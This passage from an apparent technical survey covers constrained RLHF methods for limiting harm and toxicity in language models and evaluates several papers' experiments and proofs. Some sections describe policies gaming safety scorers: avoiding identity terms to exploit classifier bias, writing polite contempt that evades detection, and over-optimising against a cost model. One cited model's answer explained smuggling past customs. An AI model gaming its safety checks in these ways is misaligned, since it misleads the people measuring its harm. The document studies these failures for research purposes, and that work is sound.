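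Adding weights to the formula makes more of a difference. A trainer can weight each rank separately, and putting all the weight on the worst fraction turns the formula into a comparison of CVaR. With all the weight on the highest of the four costs, model P improves by 1 and model Q doesn't improve, so model Q fails any positive threshold. Smoother weightings include every rank but give more weight to high costs.

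To train with this constraint, the algorithm samples responses from both models and sorts their costs. It compares the two lists using a smoothed version of optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. The smoothing provides usable gradients. Each response then receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for every rank whose cost is at least as high as its own. A Lagrange multiplier scales the bonus and adjusts during training, as in Safe RLHF.

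Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harm. They set RAD's required improvement in cost to 10. Because the instruction-tuned model's average cost was about zero, they set Safe RLHF's threshold to −10 to make the comparison fair. They trained each version three times and used the same cost model to score the answers to held-out prompts.

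The instruction-tuned model gave safe answers 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. RAD with CVaR weights reached 97%, three smoother weightings reached about 96%, and a fourth reached 94%. Equal weights gave 92%, which fits the theory, since that constraint is close to an ordinary limit on the average. Putting nearly all the weight on a single rank gave 88%, with large differences between runs. Chittepu and colleagues write that the RAD models consistently beat both baselines, but these last two of the seven versions did no better than Safe RLHF.

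Four versions roughly matched Safe RLHF on helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, while the versions with CVaR, linear and single-rank weights did worse. The harm results come from the cost model used in training, though the researchers also ran a separate test on unfamiliar prompts.

The CVaR version had clearly lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst part of the distribution, but its average cost was higher, by about 9% of Safe RLHF's improvement over the instruction-tuned model. Someone comparing only average costs would have judged the CVaR version more harmful, even though it gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as Safe RLHF.

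## How the limit is enforced during training

Once a trainer has chosen a cost model, a statistic and a threshold, the algorithm must find a policy within the limit. Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below. Several groups have kept the limit on the average cost but changed how training enforces it. They object that the multiplier reacts late, that training three models takes a lot of compute, and that the theory doesn't apply to the final model.

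### Delay, swings and the final model

The multiplier adds up past violations. Suppose the average cost stays 2 above the limit for ten updates. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2 per update, so it has gained 2 by the time the policy responds. If the policy then settles at 0.5 below the limit, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update and needs 40 updates to lose that gain. Meanwhile, training sacrifices helpfulness to reduce a cost that is already within the limit. Once the multiplier is low enough, the policy can drift back over the limit and start the cycle again.

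It is less clear how much this matters for language models. In one run, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* let the weight on the cost vary between 3 and 10, and many of the model's answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training, remained unsafe. The paper attributes this to instability. A fixed weight of 30 moved every answer into the safe region, although many became less helpful. But that weight was at least three times as large, so the difference may come from the stronger penalty rather than from keeping the weight fixed.

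*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves that its method comes close to meeting the limit, but the proof applies to a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced. In the example with responses A and B, the policy met the limit only on average over a three-step cycle, so a developer who draws one policy at random and releases it has a one-in-three chance of releasing a model that is always harmful.

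Randomly choosing one of the policy's versions for each prompt would solve this, but the developer would have to store and run them all. Averaging the versions' parameters isn't a substitute, because the resulting network may not match their average behavior. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* aims for a guarantee about the final policy instead. A simpler remedy, used in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, is to measure every version and keep the most helpful one within the limit.

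### Constrained GRPO

Trainers who replace PPO with GRPO face another problem, because GRPO normalises scores within each group of responses. With both a reward $R$ and a cost $C$, the trainer can do this in either order. One option is to combine them using the multiplier $L$ and then normalise the result:

$$A = \frac{(R-\bar R) - L\,(C-\bar C)}{\sigma_{R-LC}} .$$

The other is to normalise each separately and then combine them:

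$$A = \frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - L\,\frac{C-\bar C}{\sigma_C} .$$

Bars denote group means and $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recommend normalising separately. (They also scale the weights on reward and cost to add up to one, so $L$ here is the ratio between the two.)

Separate normalisation changes what the multiplier means. Multiplying the second formula by $\sigma_R$ changes the size of the update for that group but not the balance between reward and cost, and it gives

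$$(R-\bar R) - L\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}\,(C-\bar C) .$$

In the original units, a multiplier of $L$ therefore acts as a weight of $L\sigma_R/\sigma_C$, which differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose $L$ is 2 and the rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Four responses to an abusive prompt have costs of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the cost's standard deviation is about 2.2 and the effective weight is 0.9. Four responses to an innocent prompt have costs of −3.1, −3.0, −3.0 and −2.9, so the standard deviation is 0.07 and the effective weight is 28. Training penalizes each unit of cost about 30 times as heavily on the innocent prompt, even though every response to it is already safe.

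Girgis and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using a cost that is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. A group with no violations has identical costs, so it creates no pressure. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one violation and 0.5 with four, so the effective weight varies much less. The threshold is also easy to interpret, because a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of responses may break the rule. A trainer could treat toxicity the same way by counting every response that scores 0.5 or more as a violation. Using the raw scores would magnify tiny differences between harmless responses, as in the example.

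One argument against combining reward and cost before normalising them is that the multiplier $L$ also appears in the denominator. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, raising $L$ from 1 to 10 increases the weight on the normalised cost only from 0.71 to 0.995, while the weight on the normalised reward falls from 0.71 to 0.10. With several constraints, a stricter penalty for breaking one also weakens the others. Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$ has a similar effect, but it doesn't depend on how much the scores vary within each group.

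Separate normalisation also makes the weight vary between prompts, whereas the best policy under a limit on the average uses the same weight for all of them. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. The multiplier still rises while there are too many violations, so training can meet the limit, but it may lose more reward than necessary.

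They support their recommendation with three experiments, two of which didn't involve generating text. In one, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running its battery low. With separate normalisation, violations rose towards the permitted rate and results varied less across five runs. Combining before normalising pushed violations close to zero early in training and kept them there, so the agent was more cautious than the limits required.

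In another experiment, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned routes for a car. Separate normalisation scored 0.774 overall in ordinary scenes and 0.516 in harder ones, while combining first scored 0.743 and 0.436. Even so, the car stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of the ordinary test scenes, below the 99% that training had aimed for.

The experiment on text used school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints.

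| Model size | PPO with multipliers | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Separate normalisation beat combining first at every model size, though PPO did about as well on the largest model. None of the experiments measured toxicity or any other harm in text. The advantage may not carry over to toxicity, because a toxicity classifier makes mistakes, while a program can check a sum reliably.

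### A fixed penalty that acts only above the limit

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* does without a changing multiplier. Apart from the KL penalty, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a constant weight $\lambda$. While the average cost is within the limit, the penalty is zero and only the reward counts. When the average exceeds the limit, the full weight applies at once, so there is no delay while a multiplier builds up. RePO also replaces negative values with zero, but it does so for each response and not for the average.

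This penalty is much less sensitive to the choice of weight than an ordinary fixed penalty. In the example with A and B, a policy that gives A with probability $p$ has an average reward of $2+p$ and an average cost of $3p-1$, and the limit is zero. The objective is therefore

$$2 + p - \lambda \max(3p - 1,\, 0) .$$

For any $\lambda$ above 1/3, the best policy is $p = 1/3$, the most helpful policy within the limit. If $\lambda$ is below 1/3, the penalty is too weak and the best policy always gives A. An ordinary fixed penalty without the KL term does not make $p = 1/3$ the only best policy at any weight.

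The paper proves in general that a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit, provided that the reward always lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and training finds the exact optimum. The resulting policy also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit exactly, which is possible because it may exceed the limit slightly.

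The proof wrongly assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero, which doesn't follow from the stated bound. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 1, every permitted response has a reward of −1, and a forbidden response has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by $1.5\varepsilon$. With a weight of $\lambda = 1/\varepsilon$, the forbidden response scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the permitted responses' −1, so the optimal policy exceeds the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ fixes the theorem.

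The guarantee is weak at practical weights. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10, guaranteeing that the average cost exceeds the limit by no more than 0.01 would require a weight of 2,000. A weight of 30, the high setting in the paper's comparison, would guarantee only that the excess is no more than 0.67, on a cost scale of 0 to 1. The experimenters chose their working weight by trying several values, without using $R_{\max}$. The term "certifiable" therefore applies to an ideal optimum, not to the model they trained.

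The limit still applies to the average cost, so safety compensation, in which safe responses offset harmful ones, remains possible. The paper's new cost model restricts it by outputting a probability of harm. With a limit of 0.05, it takes 19 responses with a cost of 0 to offset one with a cost of 1, whereas on Safe RLHF's scale one firm refusal can be enough.

### The claim of fivefold efficiency

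*Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes its model as five times as efficient as Safe RLHF, based on 120 unseen jailbreak prompts to which the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The prompts came from the dataset that the same team had built for its new cost model. That cost model had guided training and also scored the answers. A policy trained to get low scores from a cost model will naturally do well when the same cost model evaluates its answers.

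Human judges saw a much smaller difference. On 1,172 prompts, they found the new model's answer more harmless in 677 cases and Safe RLHF's in 455, with 40 ties. On the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, a public benchmark, they counted 191 correct refusals from the new model and 179 from Safe RLHF.

The most useful evidence comes from a test that varied the cost model and the enforcement method separately. Human evaluators judged the answers, and the prompts again came from the team's own dataset.

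| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the enforcement raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 percentage points with Safe RLHF's cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. The scale of the costs may explain part of this difference. The new model's costs lie between 0 and 1, so they can exceed their limit only by a fraction, while Safe RLHF's costs can exceed theirs by several units. If the multiplier kept its old learning rate, it would have risen much more slowly with the new cost model and penalised harm too lightly. In that case, the table shows only that the fixed penalty beat a poorly tuned multiplier.

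On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data, the baseline, an older cost model, marked 422 of 466 safe responses as harmful. Its overall accuracy was only 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues had measured about 86% on their own held-out data. The paper attributes the low accuracy to the ranking loss, arguing that the number of ranked pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of safety labels grows only linearly. It calculates that with five responses, the rankings can raise a safe response's cost to about +0.1 merely because another response is safer.

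But Safe RLHF's loss includes two safety labels for every ranked pair, so the number of labels grows with the number of pairs. Correcting for this, and keeping the safer response's cost at −0.9 as in the paper, gives the other response a cost of −0.45, which is still safe. The low accuracy probably has another cause, such as a different input format or cut-off.

### Constrained DPO

Other researchers have kept the constraint but dropped reinforcement learning. DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO, but it requires labels showing which response in each pair is better overall. A dataset that ranks helpfulness and harm separately doesn't provide those labels.

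*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* gets the missing label from a reward model and a cost model, both of which must be trained beforehand. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It computes $r - \lambda c$ for both responses in each of 15,000 pairs and marks the one with the higher value as preferred.
2. It trains the policy on these labels with DPO.
3. The new policy answers 1,000 prompts four times each, and the cost model scores the answers.
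4. The algorithm updates the multiplier from the average cost.

For example, in one pair of responses, A and B, the preferred response switches from A to B when the multiplier passes 1/3. The multiplier settled at around 0.4 over 15 rounds.

The paper proves, as Huang and colleagues did, that the right multiplier solves the constrained problem. It also shows that DPO finds the best policy for a given multiplier if the dataset is very large and its labels are drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that a response with a slightly lower value is often labeled as preferred. The experiment always labeled the response with the higher value as preferred, whether the difference was 0.01 or 10, so the guarantee about DPO doesn't strictly apply.

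The experiment used Llama 2 7B, and published reward and cost models scored answers to 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, multiplier 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
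| Constrained DPO, multiplier 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

The limit was zero, so the paper selects the last model as the best. That model earned far more reward than Beaver-v1 while meeting the constraint. However, if its costs were spread symmetrically around the average, nearly half its answers would have been harmful. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, it explained how to find a route and hide the goods from customs. The model trained with a multiplier of 1 described how to import goods legally.

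The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven, because Beaver-v1 started from an older model and the scorers that judged constrained DPO also produced its training labels. Still, the results show that the method can keep an average close to a chosen limit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

### SafeDPO and primal-dual DPO

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains only the policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes it as swapping the two responses in a preference pair when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, then running DPO. A safe response is therefore always preferred to an unsafe one, however much less helpful it is. SafeDPO has no multiplier to tune, but it also has no threshold, so a developer cannot specify how much harm to accept. According to the same paper, SafeDPO has no guarantee about the policy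 it produces.

Primal-dual DPO, the paper's own method, trains two models. The first, $\pi_r$, learns from helpfulness rankings by ordinary DPO, and its probabilities then stand in for a reward model. The second is the policy itself, which learns from harm rankings. For a given multiplier, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_r(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{-\lambda\,(c(x,y_h) - c(x,y_l))/\beta} ,$$

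where $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The policy starts from the helpful model's odds and lowers them according to the difference in cost. Rearranging the formula expresses the difference in cost through the two models' probabilities. Training puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits it to the harm rankings, so it needs no separate cost model.

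The multiplier is harder to set without a cost model, because updating it requires the average cost of the current policy's answers. In theory, several people could label each sampled answer as safe or harmful, and the algorithm would convert the share of harmful labels into log-odds. This would be expensive, so the main experiments fix the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These versions save memory but don't adjust the multiplier to meet a limit. Another version adjusts it using a published Beaver cost model. That version took less than an hour of additional training and gave clearly better results, but it depends on a third model that somebody else has already trained.

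The theoretical guarantee has limited practical use, even apart from its reliance on a randomly drawn policy. It assumes that a strictly safe policy exists and that the search is restricted to certain policies, but the experiments don't restrict the search this way. The error bound also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token responses, so the bound is almost useless for ordinary text unless the dataset is impossibly large.

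All methods in the experiments used Alpaca-7B, and the answers were scored with the Beaver-v1 reward and cost models. On the Safe RLHF project's test prompts, primal-dual DPO did better than SafeDPO but worse than Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO did better than both. Beaver-v3 had three rounds of new labels and red-teaming, so its lead on the Safe RLHF prompts doesn't show that PPO enforces a limit better than DPO.

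A comparison in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* suggests that the choice between PPO and DPO may matter little for harmlessness. Human judges compared the paper's PPO-trained model with P-SACPO, a variant of the DPO-based SACPO. On harmlessness, they rated 948 of 1,172 pairs as ties and preferred the PPO-trained model in 127 and P-SACPO in 97. The PPO-trained model had a larger advantage in helpfulness, with 432 wins and 258 losses.

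### Enforcing the limit at generation time

A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene while it generates text. RECT, a method from 2023, does this using a theory from safe reinforcement learning about dead ends, which are states from which a bad outcome is certain. In text, a half-finished insult may come close to one. A small separate model estimates how likely the finished text is to be toxic if a given token comes next. If the estimate is 90%, RECT caps that token's probability at 10%. A token with an estimate of 20% can keep a probability of up to 80%, so most ordinary words are unaffected.

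*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) uses the Lagrange multiplier at inference time to weight the cost in a combined score that guides generation.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* tests a simpler approach. The model writes ten candidate answers, and the algorithm returns the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda \max(c - d, 0)$. This rule applies the limit to each answer rather than to an average, so a safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. A human expert reviewed the selected answers to 80 prompts and judged 76 safe when the paper's model wrote the candidates, compared with 49 when the Safe RLHF model wrote them.

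The rule can't help when all ten candidates are harmful, so the system needs a standard refusal for those cases. If each candidate has an independent 50% chance of being safe, all ten are harmful on about one prompt in a thousand. If the chance is only 10%, as it might be for a successful jailbreak, this happens on 35% of prompts.

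## What a satisfied constraint shows about toxicity

An average cost under the limit at the end of training shows that the model is seldom toxic only if two conditions hold. The sampled responses on which the developer measured the cost must represent what the model writes in reply to similar prompts, and the scores, which a neural network produced, must track toxicity. Limiting the share of toxic responses instead of the average cost would prevent safety compensation, but both conditions would still have to hold.

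### What a clean sample rules out

Leave scoring errors aside for now, and imagine that a careful reader checks every response. If the model is toxic at a rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

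With 3,000 clean responses, the 95% upper bound on the model's toxicity rate is about 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would produce at least one toxic response in more than 95% of samples of that size. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be just under 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean responses. If the reader finds three toxic responses in 3,000, the observed rate is 0.1% and the bound rises to about 0.26%.

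The responses also have to be independent. On RealToxicityPrompts, 3,000 continuations might come from only 120 prompts with 25 continuations each. In the worst case, the model is always toxic on certain prompts and never on others. The 3,000 continuations then carry no more information than 120 would, so the bound is about 2.5%. Drawing one continuation for each of 3,000 prompts avoids this problem.

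Reusing a sample causes a different error. A developer who scores 20 versions of a model on the same prompts and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, so its score will tend to overstate how good the model is. Running the final check on prompts that weren't used in training or selection avoids this.

### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a check into Safe RLHF. Their method, high-confidence RLHF, has four steps:

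1. The algorithm splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. It trains the policy on the first set, with a Lagrange multiplier, against a limit that is deliberately stricter than the real one.
3. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. If the bound is within the real limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

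The bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test. With $m$ held-out answers, an average cost $\bar c$ and a standard deviation $s$, it is

$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} ,$$

where $t$ depends on the accepted risk $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.1$ and a large sample, $t$ is about 1.28. Suppose that 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 10 and the limit is zero. The bound then lies about 0.2 above the measured average, so a model with an average cost of −0.1 fails the test and one with −0.3 passes.

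A model trained exactly to the limit would fail this test nine times out of ten. The second step therefore replaces the usual constraint with

$$\bar c + K s \le d ,$$

where $K$ allows for noise in the training batches and for the size of the held-out set. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the two allowances by 4 and 2, values that worked well in their experiments. With batches of 100 answers and the other figures as above, $K$ is about 0.56, and the policy has to reach an average cost of −5.6 to satisfy a limit of zero.

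The margin grows with the spread of the costs, so a policy that mixes very safe answers with harmful ones must reach a lower average cost than a consistent policy. This requirement discourages some safety compensation. The standard deviation is an imprecise way to do this, because an unusually safe answer widens the spread just as a harmful one does.

Under the theorem, the procedure has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The theorem does not bound the share of passing models that exceed it. If 100 teams each trained a model slightly over the limit and tested it with $\delta = 0.1$, up to ten might pass by luck, and all of those would be over the limit. The guarantee also covers only a single run. If a team retrains and retests after each failure, its probability of passing a bad model can rise to about 65% over ten independent tests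 at 10% each.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. To check the guarantee, they repeated the procedure 30 times on the smallest, with 1,000 training examples, a limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$. No run returned a model over the limit. By the earlier formula, no failures in 30 independent runs rules out a failure rate above about 9.5%, which only just supports the promised 10%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because their training sets were resampled from the same data. All 30 models passed the held-out test, so the experiment shows that the strict training limit worked but not that the test can catch a bad model.

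In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B once at each of five limits, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held out for the safety test. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while high-confidence RLHF met all five. High-confidence RLHF trains against a stricter limit than the one it has to meet, so Safe RLHF might have done as well with a similar margin.

GPT-4 compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 unseen prompts. It rated the high-confidence model's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29. On helpfulness, the high-confidence model won 55 to 30. On prompts from the Safe RLHF project, which include a category for insults, the high-confidence model won 28% of comparisons and lost 17%.

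The theorem covers the average of a learned cost, and that cost is harder to interpret here than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on harm rankings and dropped the classification terms that make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. The Safe RLHF team had found that zero means little on a scale learned this way, so a model can pass the test at a limit of zero even if people would not judge its average answer safe.

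If each toxic response had a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0, the theorem would have a clearer meaning, because the average cost would be the toxicity rate. But the t-test is unreliable for rare events. It assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the sample contains few or no toxic responses. If all 3,000 responses are clean, the standard deviation and the bound are both zero, so the test would appear to prove that the model is never toxic. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that is valid for any bounded cost, but its 95% bound is very loose here, at 2.2% for the same 3,000 responses. The simple formula at the start of this section is therefore the better choice for a toxicity rate.

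### What a flagged response means

In practice a classifier, not a careful reader, usually decides which responses are toxic. Suppose that 2% of a model's responses are toxic and that the classifier is right 86% of the time on both toxic and clean responses, about the overall accuracy of Safe RLHF's cost model in the later rounds. For 10,000 responses, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
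|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 172 | 28 | 200 |
| Clean | 1,372 | 8,428 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,544 | 8,456 | 10,000 |

Only 172 of the 1,544 flagged responses (about 11%) are toxic. The measured toxicity rate is 15.4%, nearly eight times the true rate of 2%. If training halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to 14.7%, and removing all toxicity would bring it to 14%. The policy could therefore meet a 10% limit on flagged responses only by writing fewer of the clean responses that the classifier wrongly flags.

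Known error rates allow a correction. If the classifier flags a share $a$ of toxic responses and a share $b$ of clean ones, and flags a share $f$ overall, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{f-b}{a-b} .$$

In the example, this gives (0.1544 − 0.14)/(0.86 − 0.14) = 0.02, the correct value. But the estimate is very sensitive to $b$. A trainer who believed that the classifier wrongly flags 13% of clean responses, when the true figure is 14%, would get 3.3% instead of 2%.

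Training also changes the classifier's error rates, because it discourages whatever the classifier flags. If training eliminated the 172 toxic responses the classifier caught and left the 28 it missed, the classifier would detect none of the remaining toxicity, although it caught 86% before training. Error rates measured on other text or on the untrained model therefore can't be applied to the trained one.

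### Identity terms, dialects and polite abuse

These errors affect some subjects and speakers more than others. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, cite later work showing that it disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs, while missing much of the hate directed at marginalised groups. Scores also vary by language, with an abusive Hindi word scoring 0.10 and the same insult in English scoring 0.97. Outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the training data.

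A policy can exploit this bias to meet a limit. Suppose that a classifier gives harmless sentences about Muslims an average score of 0.30 and all other sentences 0.10, and that the limit on the average is 0.12. A model that mentions Muslims in a fifth of its responses averages 0.14 and exceeds the limit. If it mentions them half as often, it averages 0.12 and meets the limit, though its responses are no less toxic.

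Researchers had found this kind of damage by 2021, before most of the reinforcement learning experiments described here. According to Faal and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification reduced language models' coverage of marginalised groups and their dialects, and Xu and colleagues found that it made models less able to represent the language those groups use. Stronger detoxification made the bias worse.

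Faal and colleagues designed the six-task reward classifier in Reinforce-Detoxify to correct this. They first trained it on the five harder tasks, which cover identities and kinds of toxicity. After two passes through the data, they added the simple task of deciding whether text is toxic.

For that decision, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This excluded about 396,000 of the 1.8 million comments, which only a minority of raters had called toxic. The classifier therefore learned to judge toxicity from comparatively clear cases, but a reward also has to score borderline text.

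To test the correction, Faal and colleagues had the trained GPT-2 continue the gender, race and religion prompts from BOLD, a collection of about 23,700 sentence openings, mostly about people and groups. Reinforce-Detoxify produced less toxic text than the untrained model and three rival methods for every identity group. But both measures were toxicity scores from Perspective, which has identity biases of its own. A model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned Sikhs would also score well, so the result doesn't show that the trained model still writes about these groups as readily as before.

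Classifiers also miss toxicity that contains no offensive words. A sentence such as "People like you always need things explained twice" may be a mild complaint or a racist taunt, depending on who says it to whom. Perspective scores only the text, so it gives both the same score. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared Perspective with human coders on tweets by members of the US Congress. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was no higher than 0.33 for political incivility at any threshold. They also cite research showing that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which readers need background knowledge to recognise.

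Incivility and hate speech aren't quite what Perspective is meant to detect, so these results partly reflect a mismatch of definitions. The results still matter for reinforcement learning, because a policy penalised for slurs can learn to produce polite text that conveys the same contempt. For example, a reply from Falcon that complimented a racist remark was objectionable but scored only 0.32.

Perspective may also miss toxicity that appears late in a long text. According to a 2023 study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit that its published documentation omits. The 20-token continuations of RealToxicityPrompts fit easily within this limit, but a chat model's 300-word answer is perhaps 1,800 characters long, and an insult in its last two thirds would not affect the score.

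### When the scorer changes

A constraint can also become satisfied, or stop being satisfied, without any change in the model. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after they were first scored. The average toxicity of the same prompts had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, so they would have broken a limit of 0.25 on the average in 2020 but met it in 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

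The changes also alter model rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models by the share of their continuations that Perspective flagged as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations, 13 models had different results and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd on the same text. Models added to the benchmark recently kept their scores, so the old ranking had combined scores from different versions of Perspective.

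Recent detoxification results also shifted. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method from 2022, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. Rescoring also lowered the other methods' older scores, so UDDIA looked worse relative to them. A new method therefore gains an unearned advantage if its inventors score it today but copy other methods' scores from earlier papers. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text in a comparison and publishing the date of scoring.

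As of October 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access after February and won't help users migrate before the service closes in December. After that, nobody will be able to check whether a new model meets a limit defined in Perspective scores. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers compare a replacement with the original on those texts. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. A downloaded copy of toxic-bert, for example, will give the same scores next year, but it will also keep the biases it learned from Jigsaw's data.

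### Over-optimisation

Even a fixed scorer becomes less reliable as a policy trains against it. A learned score is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and training pushes the policy towards outputs the proxy rates highly, including those it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled the data for training a second, proxy model, and the policy then trained against the proxy. Beyond a certain point, raising the proxy reward lowered the gold reward, an effect known as over-optimisation.

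The danger with a cost model is that it may assign a low cost to a harmful response. Such errors may be rare at first, but the multiplier penalises the harmful responses that the cost model scores correctly, so the errors make up a growing share of the remaining harm. A constraint gives some protection because the pressure to lower the cost eases once the policy is within the limit.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method. They used constraints to stop the policy from pursuing a reward too far, not to limit harm. In their experiments, GPT-2 wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and another measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic measures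 in place of human ratings.

They first trained on each reward alone and found that the evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. They call the reward value where the score peaked the proxy point. When they trained on both rewards together, the best combination of values differed from the two separate peaks, because the rewards were correlated and raising one affected the other.

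Moskovitz and colleagues then trained the policy to reach these points without exceeding them. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its proxy point. Each reward has its own multiplier, which adjusts during training. They report that this improved the evaluation score. Finding the points normally takes several complete training runs, so they also describe a version that searches for them during a single run. Both versions need regular measurements of the true goal, which for toxicity would mean human ratings.

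A trainer could apply the same method to toxicity by lowering the classifier's score only until human raters stop noticing an improvement. These experiments don't show how well that would work, because neither reward measured harm.

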